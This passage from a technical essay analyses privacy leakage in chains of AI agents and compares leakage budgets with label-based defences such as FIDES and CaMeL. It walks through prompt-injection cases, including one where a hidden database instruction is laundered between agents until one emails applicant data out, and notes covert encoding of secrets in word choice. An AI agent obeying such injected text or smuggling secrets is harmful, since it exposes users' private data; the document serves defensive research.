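and their proof drops the subtracted part. If it is kept, it cancels the first term of the split, and the total is at most ε₂ + ε₁. Dropping the corresponding part at every later agent produces the powers of two.

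No bound smaller than the sum of the individual leakages holds in general. Suppose each agent has a random secret bit and adds to the message it received a report of that bit that is correct with probability 0.9. Each report leaks 0.531 bits, so five agents leak 2.66 bits, which equals the sum. The bound with doubling gives 16.5 bits, although the five secrets contain only 5 bits in total.

The sum is still a valid bound when the agents' secrets are correlated, as long as their other inputs are independent of the secrets and of one another. If the last agent's secret is correlated with the earlier ones, as when two agents hold records about the same patient, knowing it can only reduce what the earlier message adds.

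In the plain sum, early and late agents have equal weight, so the theorem gives no reason to protect early agents more strictly. To support this advice, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri cite an experiment that compared training with no limits on leakage, limits for only the early agents, and limits for all agents. Limiting the early agents' leakage helped considerably, and limiting all agents' leakage helped most. The experiment didn't test limiting only the later agents' leakage, so it doesn't show that early leaks matter more.

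### Shared inputs and visible messages

The sum of the local leakages can fail to bound the total leakage when agents share an input. Let S₁ be a secret bit and D a fair random bit that two agents both receive. The first agent outputs O₁ = S₁ XOR D, and the second outputs O₂ = O₁ XOR D, which equals S₁. O₁ is uniformly random for either value of S₁, so I(O₁; S₁) = 0. The second agent's own secret, S₂, does not affect O₂, so I(O₂; S₂) = 0. Both local leakages are zero, yet the final output reveals one bit. The bound with doubling also fails, because any multiple of zero is zero.

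Strictly applied, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri's assumptions exclude this case because they require O₂ to depend on S₁ and D only through O₁. But their description of the system does not exclude it, and agents in a sequence commonly read the same user request or documents. For instance, one agent might replace patients' names in a report with random codes, so that the report looks safe to anyone without the table of codes, while a later agent has the table and puts the names back.

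The designer can correct the sum by measuring each local leakage with the shared input known, as I(O_i; S_i | D). In the example, someone who knows D can read S₁ from O₁, so the first agent's leakage is 1 bit and the sum is correct again. This works for any number of agents if D contains all their shared inputs and is independent of the secrets, because the argument for the plain sum then applies with D fixed. Knowing D can only increase what the final output reveals, so the result also covers an attacker who doesn't know D. These conditional leakages are harder to obtain, because the designer has to identify every input that two agents share, including files, memory and random seeds.

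The sum of the local leakages can also understate what an observer learns from seeing every message instead of only the last one. Suppose the first agent outputs O₁, a noisy report of its secret bit that is correct with probability 0.9, and the second outputs O₂ = O₁ XOR S₂, where S₂ is a random secret bit. The local leakages are 0.531 bits and zero. An attacker who sees only O₂ learns 0.531 bits about whether the two secrets are equal, which does not exceed the sum. But an attacker who sees both messages can compute S₂ exactly and learns 1.531 bits in total, even though the agents share no inputs. A bound that covers this attacker must use the second agent's leakage given the message it received, I(O₂; S₂ | O₁), which is 1 bit.

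Such observers are realistic, since they include other agents, outside services that the agents call, and people with access to logs. In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) tested systems in which a coordinating agent assigns work to others. Sensitive data leaked through 68.8 percent of the messages between agents and 27.2 percent of the final outputs. Audits of the final outputs alone missed 41.7 percent of the violations.

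### What the experiments measured

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri also trained sequences of two to five agents on several sets of questions, including MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions. The secrets were numerical representations of each agent's private prompt, routing information or policy settings, not patient records. They estimated local leakage by training a small neural network to distinguish real pairs of output and secret from shuffled pairs. The better the network does, the higher the estimate. "Regularised" training penalises the agents for high estimates. The table gives the results for agents based on the model LLaMA-7B. The sums are the averages multiplied by the number of agents.

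| Agents | Average local leakage, ordinary training | Average local leakage, regularised training | Sum, ordinary training | Sum, regularised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 2.10 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 3.60 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 1.05 | 0.14 | 5.25 | 0.70 |

Regularised training cuts the estimates by nearly 90 percent at every length. It also lowers the success rate on harmless questions, from 95 to 89 percent with two agents and from 87 to 81 percent with five.

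Asif and Mohammadi Amiri's theorem uses the local leakages to bound what the final output reveals about all the secrets together. Their experiment averages the local leakages and never estimates that total. They present the rise in this average from 0.49 to 1.05 as confirmation of the theorem, but the theorem does not imply that local leakage should rise as a sequence gets longer.

The average also covers a different set of agents at each sequence length. The fourth agent rewrites messages to remove sensitive content, and the fifth checks compliance. If the earlier agents leaked the same amount in every sequence, the local leakages of the third, fourth and fifth agents, calculated from the sums, would be 1.12, 1.50 and 1.65. The average could then rise only because the added agents leak more about their own instructions. A real test would hold the local leakages fixed, add agents and estimate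 how much information the final output contains about all the secrets.

A simpler mechanism can make longer sequences riskier. *PRISM* (2026) considers agents that add to a shared text, so once a secret appears, every later agent can see it. If each of n later agents repeats the secret with probability at least δ, whatever the others have done, the chance that at least one repeats it is at least 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ. With δ = 0.1, this bound is 27 percent for three agents and 65 percent for ten. In tests with one to four agents, the leak rate rose with each added agent. When each agent's probability is exactly δ, the risk is again at most the sum of the individual risks, nδ.

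The leakage estimates are also a weakness, because a composition theorem needs upper bounds on local leakage and the neural network's estimate is, apart from sampling error, a lower bound. A better network might detect a connection that this one missed. Regularised training may make this worse by rewarding agents for hiding information from one particular network. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri also trained a separate attacker to predict the secrets from the agents' outputs, and its accuracy fell towards chance as the penalty increased. That is encouraging, but as with any measured attack, a stronger attacker might do better.

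Even if these estimates were exact, they would allow substantial leaks. *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas, 2026) uses an inequality that converts mutual information into a limit on an attacker's success. If the estimates use natural logarithms, as is usual, a leakage of 0.06 means that an attacker has at most a 67 percent chance of correctly guessing a yes-or-no fact whose two answers are equally likely. At 0.49 the limit is 95 percent, and above 0.69 there is no limit. Because mutual information is an average, a leakage of 0.06 would also allow an agent to print a random 10-bit secret in full about once in 115 runs.

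Zhu and colleagues describe a system that enforces a limit on leakage instead of estimating it. The system answers questions about a model trained on secret data, and attackers may choose each question after seeing the earlier answers. Before each answer, the system computes what an ideal attacker would now believe about the secret and sets the noise based on those beliefs instead of the original prior. The limits for individual answers then add up to a valid limit on total leakage. In a test on image classification, the system answered with 87.79 percent accuracy. Under the limit used in that test, an attacker who had asked a million questions could correctly tell whether a given image was in the training data at most 51.08 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing.

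The system assumes that the secret is one of 128 possible training sets, keeps a model trained on each, and runs all 128 models for every question. A similar system for agents would have to run each agent on every possible value of its secret and add noise to its messages while keeping them useful to the next agent.

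## Leakage budgets compared with absolute barriers for AI agents

Designers who cannot calculate how much an agent leaks can instead forbid certain data flows. Several recent systems do this by attaching labels to data. Ordinary software outside the language model tracks the labels as the agent works and blocks any action that would send data somewhere its label forbids. Persuading the model does not defeat the check, because the model does not decide which actions are allowed.

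These systems mainly address prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other text that an agent reads during a task. For example, an agent summarising a mailbox might forward the newest email to a stranger because a message in the mailbox told it to.

### Labels that follow the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that puts two labels on each piece of data. One lists who may read it, and the other records whether it came from a trusted source. When the agent combines data, FIDES combines the labels. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text based on both. A mixture of trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted.

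Before each tool call (a request to other software, such as an email program), FIDES checks the labels against a policy. A strict policy allows a message only if every recipient may read everything in it, and allows a payment only if the decision to pay came from trusted data. This policy would stop a simple agent from doing most work, because one untrusted email in the model's context makes every later decision untrusted. FIDES therefore stores untrusted data in variables, which the planning model can pass to tools without reading. A separate model with no access to tools can answer questions about a variable's contents, and its answer goes into another variable.

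Costa and colleagues show that label tracking can enforce explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. Explicit secrecy prevents an agent from sending out a secret or text derived from one, but it doesn't limit what an observer can learn from the agent's choice of actions. Costa and colleagues consider noninterference too restrictive because it would essentially forbid any action with publicly visible effects after the agent has read a secret. Leakage through the choice of actions can be substantial. If an observer sees which of ten tools an agent calls at each step, twenty steps have 10²⁰ possible sequences and can reveal up to 66 bits.

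The tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings. With GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent without policies. None succeeded against FIDES with policies on, after Costa and colleagues excluded cases that the benchmark scored incorrectly. The table gives the percentage of tasks that agents using OpenAI's o1 completed when there were no attacks.

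| Setting | Basic agent, no policies | Basic agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 70.0 | 48.0 | 64.5 |
| Travel | 82.0 | 75.0 | 68.0 |
| Banking | 96.2 | 37.5 | 56.2 |
| Slack | 87.6 | 17.1 | 54.3 |

FIDES completes about 62 percent of all 97 tasks, compared with 81 percent for the unprotected agent and 45 percent for the basic agent with policies.

### CaMeL and plans made in advance

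CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, determines what the agent will do before the agent reads anything untrusted. A planning model receives only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program. A second model, which has no tools, extracts facts from untrusted text when the program calls it. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its sources and permitted readers.

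*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the main guarantee control-flow integrity, which means that untrusted data cannot add a step to the plan. That data can still decide which planned branches the program takes, so ten successive yes-or-no branches give an attacker up to 10 bits of influence. An attacker can also change the values a correct plan uses, such as the address in "send the report to the address in this document". CaMeL handles this with policies that check the labels at each tool call.

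These policies prevent agents from completing many tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two models. Turning the policies on reduced the completion rates from 67 and 71 percent to 37.5 percent for both models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) ran all 97 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL completed 49 and its policies blocked 26, while in the other 22 the plan did not do what the user wanted. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version of CaMeL, which stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The three tests used different models and set-ups, so they give a range for the loss in completed tasks, not a single figure.

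Some blocked tasks require the flow that the policy forbids. For example, a user who asks an agent to pay the bill in an attached file wants untrusted data to determine a payment. Garby and colleagues therefore built a banking agent whose plan can relabel chosen untrusted values as trusted. Using Qwen3.7-plus, the agent completed 36 of 48 runs with this exception and 30 without it. Across three models, attacks succeeded in only 2 of the 1,296 runs that were attacked. In both, the attacker exploited the exception by rewriting a file whose payment instructions the user had asked the agent to follow.

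FIDES also has exceptions. Some of its policies let an agent send data to someone who is not on the list of permitted readers if the decision to send it came from trusted data, on the assumption that the user intended it. The exception doesn't limit how much data the agent can send.

Label tracking can also miss flows. The program described earlier sets a public variable to 0 and then changes it to 1 if the secret is odd. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL labels a variable as secret only if the program actually changes it. When the secret is even, the variable keeps its public label, although its value reveals that the secret is even.

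### Barriers that fail between agents

Protecting each agent separately does not protect the group. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents, all using GPT-5.2: a coordinator, an agent that read a database, and an agent that sent notifications. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack, but the database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinator treated this text as untrusted data, so it did not change their plans. The coordinator then included the text in a request to the notification agent, which treats the coordinator's requests as its user's instructions. The notification agent's planning model therefore treated the hidden instruction as trusted and added a step that emailed the data out.

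Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that any group of agents arranged in this way, with at least one untrusted source, is unsafe for some user request. The proof assumes only that agents can do basic things such as passing one tool's result to another.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request that one agent sends another into an instruction and a set of variables. The instruction may not depend on any tool's output, and the receiving agent's planning model cannot read the variables, which keep their labels as they move. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9 percent of cases without CaMeL, 0.2 percent when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. The attacks were too weak to test the strongest models well, since GPT-5.5 resisted them all without any protection.

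On a separate benchmark of professional tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average and 0.85 for those two models. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran these tests without policies on data, so the results concern attackers who try to change the plan. They do not show how well the system keeps secrets, or how much keeping them would lower task success.

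### How much an exception can carry

Every exception to a barrier is a channel, so the composition bounds for min-capacity apply to it. If an observer can see at most n different outcomes, the exception leaks at most log₂ n bits, whatever happens inside the model. The same count limits how much an attacker's text can influence an action. This bound suits language models because it doesn't require knowing their output probabilities.

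For free text, the bound is too high to rule out the leak of most secrets. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can carry about 16.6 bits (log₂ 100,000), so a 500-token answer can carry about 8,300 bits, enough for 64 encryption keys of 128 bits each. Most secrets contain fewer bits than that, so one answer could reveal them in full. Ordinary answers reveal far less, but the bound has to cover a model that an attacker has induced to encode data in its choice of words.

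A yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit, but 20 of them have 1,048,576 possible patterns, enough to single out one person in a million. An attacker can choose all 20 questions in advance if each person has a unique number below one million, because each question can ask for one binary digit of that number.

The count must also include everything the observer can see. If the agent sometimes declines to answer, there are three outcomes, which carry 1.58 bits per question and 31.7 bits over 20 questions. Error messages and noticeable delays add more.

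FIDES accounts for capacity by ranking types of output. A yes-or-no value ranks below a choice from a fixed list, which ranks below free text. A policy may let a yes-or-no value from an untrusted email influence an action because that influence is limited to 1 bit. But FIDES does not add up the bits. When it combines two labels, it takes the lowest type that ranks at least as high as both, so two yes-or-no values are still labeled yes-or-no. After 20 such values the label is unchanged, although their combined influence can be 20 bits. Costa and colleagues left restricted outputs out of their experiments because few AgentDojo tasks needed them, so the results do not show how quickly such exceptions would add up in real use.

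CaMeL's policies do not naturally keep a total either, because each one checks a single tool call. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before it runs. This can enforce rules about the order of actions, but a budget also needs a running count. Costa and colleagues note that FIDES could record the full history of labelled messages and actions and test policies against it, which would be enough to enforce a budget.

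### What counting adds

A budget counts each exception toward a total limit that software can enforce. If a filter adds up min-capacities and stops at 10 bits, an attacker's chance of guessing the secret rises by a factor of at most 1,024, however the attacker chooses the questions.

Even a proved barrier can leak a whole secret over time if nothing limits how often small leaks repeat. Garby and colleagues give a computer-checked proof of a form of noninterference for every agent written in their programming language. Like most such theorems, theirs does not cover what an observer learns from whether a run finishes, which can be 1 bit per run. One such leak is small, but Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL restarts failed runs from outside the part of the system that tracks labels, so the leak can repeat until the observer has learned the whole secret.

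Barriers have a different advantage because they track where data came from rather than how an output looks by itself. In the exclusive-or example, y₂ appears completely random, so measuring its leakage separately gives zero. A label tracker still blocks y₂ because the system computed it from the secret. Lahjouji and Colaco likewise find that information-flow control is the only mechanism in their survey that addresses leakage both through combined answers and across sessions.

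### Objections to budgets

Nobody has a trustworthy ε for free text. Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Generative AI Agents*, derive one by treating each token as a release. They assume that changing one record changes the model's score for any token by at most Δ. For an answer of L tokens, this gives

ε ≤ 2ΔL / T,

where T is the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks tokens. With Δ = 1, T = 1 and 500 tokens, the bound is 1,000. Lowering it to 1 through temperature alone would take T = 1,000, at which the model would choose words almost at random. The value of Δ is also an assumption. If a question asks for a name that appears in only one record, removing that record could change the name's score by much more than 1.

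If the agent sends free text only to people whose labels allow them to read all of the text's sources, the budget only has to cover restricted answers to everyone else. When outsiders need free text, the private retrieval methods of Wu and colleagues provide a real ε guarantee, although each answer uses up some of the documents' budgets.

Leakage budgets, like privacy budgets, also face the objection that no single ledger covers every organisation that holds data about a person. A shared ledger would be sensitive because it would record who had asked about whom. But firms can agree on a total without sharing their queries. If three firms each limit leakage to 5 bits and use separate randomness, together they leak at most 15 bits, which gives an attacker at most a 3.3 percent chance of picking the right person out of a million. This relies on every firm keeping to the agreement. Barriers have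 the same weakness, since a label has no effect in a firm whose software doesn't enforce it.

Recipients can also pool what they learn. Four contractors with a limit of 5 bits each can combine their answers into 20 bits, and so can one contractor with four accounts. The limit therefore has to cover the total disclosed about the secret to all recipients, perhaps with a share reserved for each. Barriers don't prevent pooling either, because an agent that refuses to send Dan a file cannot stop Bob from reading it to him.

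A leakage budget is not enough by itself, because a total in bits ignores who receives the information. Ten bits about an illness may be what a doctor needs, but a serious breach if an employer gets them. In *1-2-3 Check*, Li, Sun and colleagues judge each flow by its sender, recipient, subject, type of information and the terms on which people share it. In one of their tests, colleagues discuss a secret about someone who joins the meeting later. A meeting summary that repeats the secret would tell the colleagues nothing new but would reveal it to the newcomer.

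Labels handle this well if they are correct, because a list of permitted readers distinguishes the doctor from the employer. Li and colleagues tested an arrangement in which one agent listed the events in a meeting, a second marked each event as private or public, and a third wrote a summary using only the events marked public. The secret still appeared in 15 percent of summaries with GPT-4o and 9 percent with Llama 3.1 70B. The third agent had no access to the transcript, so the second had presumably marked the secret as public. FIDES and CaMeL avoid this kind of mistake by labeling data by its source, but source labels are often too coarse to separate a secret from the harmless text around it.

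### How much loss a secret can bear

Leaking a given number of bits can matter little for one secret but fully reveal another. The table gives the highest possible chance of guessing a secret in one try, assuming all its values are initially equally likely.

| Secret | Before any leak | After 1 bit | After 20 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 128-bit key | 1 in 2¹²⁸ | 1 in 2¹²⁷ | 1 in 2¹⁰⁸ |
| One person in a million | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 in 1,000,000 | Certain |
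| Four-digit PIN | 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | Certain |
| Yes-or-no diagnosis | 1 in 2 | Certain | Certain |

A 128-bit key that has lost 20 bits is still safe against guessing, because trying all the remaining keys at a trillion guesses a second would take about 10 trillion years. A yes-or-no diagnosis contains at most 1 bit, so losing 1 bit reveals it completely. Short secrets therefore need an absolute barrier, or answers with so much noise that each leaks only a small fraction of a bit. A noisy answer with ε = 0.1 leaks at most 0.07 bits about a yes-or-no secret. That much noise makes an answer about one patient almost useless, but it can be acceptable in a count of many patients.

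The ledger should count min-capacity against the budget, because leakage under a known prior can be misleadingly small. If 1 percent of people have a disease, fully revealing one person's diagnosis leaks only 0.0145 bits under that prior, so a 1-bit budget would allow dozens of full disclosures.

### Critch's measure of a boundary

The AI researcher Andrew Critch uses information flow to define what separates an agent from its surroundings. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch defines the boundary of a living system as an approximate Markov blanket, a set of variables that screens off the inside from the outside. The definition divides the world at each time t into the agent's interior V, the active part of its boundary A (roughly its actions), the passive part P (roughly its perceptions) and the environment E. Infiltration is the mutual information

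I(V_(t+1), A_(t+1); E_t | V_t, A_t, P_t),

aggregated over time. It measures how much the environment affects the agent without passing through its perceptions. Exfiltration is the corresponding flow outward,

I(P_(t+1), E_(t+1); V_t | A_t, P_t, E_t),

which measures how much the interior affects the outside world other than through the agent's actions. Both are zero for a perfect boundary. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, a summary of Critch's idea, connects exfiltration with privacy.

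Exfiltration is an incomplete privacy measure because it excludes information that an agent reveals through its actions. Speech is an action, so an agent can read out its secret with no exfiltration. A designer who wanted to use exfiltration as a leakage limit would have to count the information in the actions too.

A small leak at each step can add up to full disclosure. If an agent reports a fixed secret bit at each step and is correct with probability 0.525, one report carries about 0.0018 bits, but the majority of 5,000 reports is almost certainly correct.

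Whether Critch's measure would detect this depends on how it aggregates the steps. If the environment's state includes a record of every earlier report, the flow at each step is only what the new report adds, and by the chain rule the flows sum to the true total, which approaches 1 bit. Their maximum remains 0.0018 bits, and their average falls towards zero as the run gets longer, because a one-bit secret can't leak more than 1 bit. So a limit on the maximum or the average would allow the agent to give away the whole secret, and only a limit on the sum would prevent it. If the agent keeps acquiring new secrets, the sum has no upper bound. At 0.01 bits per step, a million steps can leak 10,000 bits.

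The result also depends on which histories of the world the measure treats as likely. If an agent reveals a key only to someone who uses a certain phrase, and nobody is expected to use it, the measured leak is zero, even though an attacker who learns the phrase gets the key. Composition theorems avoid this problem by requiring each limit to hold for every possible history. Critch's measure treats everything outside the agent as one environment, so it covers recipients who pool what they learn but cannot distinguish disclosure to a doctor from disclosure to an employer.

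### Barriers by default, with metered exceptions

A hybrid design uses labels to decide who may receive data and a budget to limit what everyone else can learn. If a recipient may read everything that went into a message, the agent can send free text without using the budget. Otherwise the agent may answer only in forms the designer has approved in advance, such as yes or no, a choice from a fixed list, or a count with added noise. Each answer uses part of the budget. A choice from a fixed list uses the base-2 logarithm of the number of visible outcomes, in bits. For a noisy count, ε converts to at most 1.44ε bits about any one person, so the same budget can cover both.

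The system has to deduct a query's full leakage bound from the budget before it looks up the answer. It must also base any refusal on the leakage bounds, not the answer, because refusing only when the answer is sensitive would reveal that it is sensitive.

Suppose a hospital's agent arranges a return-to-work meeting with an employer's agent. Only the patient and the care team may read the patient's record, but the hospital allows outsiders to learn up to 6 bits about the patient's calendar. The employer's agent proposes eight meeting times, and the hospital's agent replies with one of them or "none". A reply with nine possible outcomes can reveal up to 3.17 bits, which leaves 2.83. Answering a second such request would exceed the limit, but answering a yes-or-no question about one time would not. A doctor's letter is free text, so the hospital cannot send it unless the patient adds the employer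 to the list of permitted readers.

The hospital gives the diagnosis a budget of zero, but the calendar might still reveal it. A patient who is never free on Monday, Wednesday or Friday mornings may be having dialysis. The 6-bit limit also applies to anything correlated with the calendar, but it doesn't protect a yes-or-no diagnosis. The hospital therefore has to set the limit by the smallest secret the calendar might expose. If that limit is too low to be useful, the hospital can stop answering from the calendar and ask the patient to choose a time.

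When the budget runs out, the agent can ask a person to approve the next exception. Costa and colleagues warn that frequent approval requests tire people, who then approve them without much thought. A budget lets the agent handle small exceptions alone and ask only when their total becomes significant. The budget should not renew automatically for lasting facts, such as a diagnosis, because repeated allowances would add up just as they did in Apple's data collection.

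If two agents each keep a copy of a 6-bit balance for the same secret, they can leak 12 bits between them. All the agents must therefore share one balance for each secret, either by asking a central ledger before every exception or by receiving separate shares that add up to the limit. Multi-CaMeL already carries labels from one agent to another, so the hospital's restrictions would stay attached to the calendar data when a scheduling agent passed it on. The ledger would also have to recognize the secret as it moves between agents, or a second agent could treat the data as new and start with a full balance.
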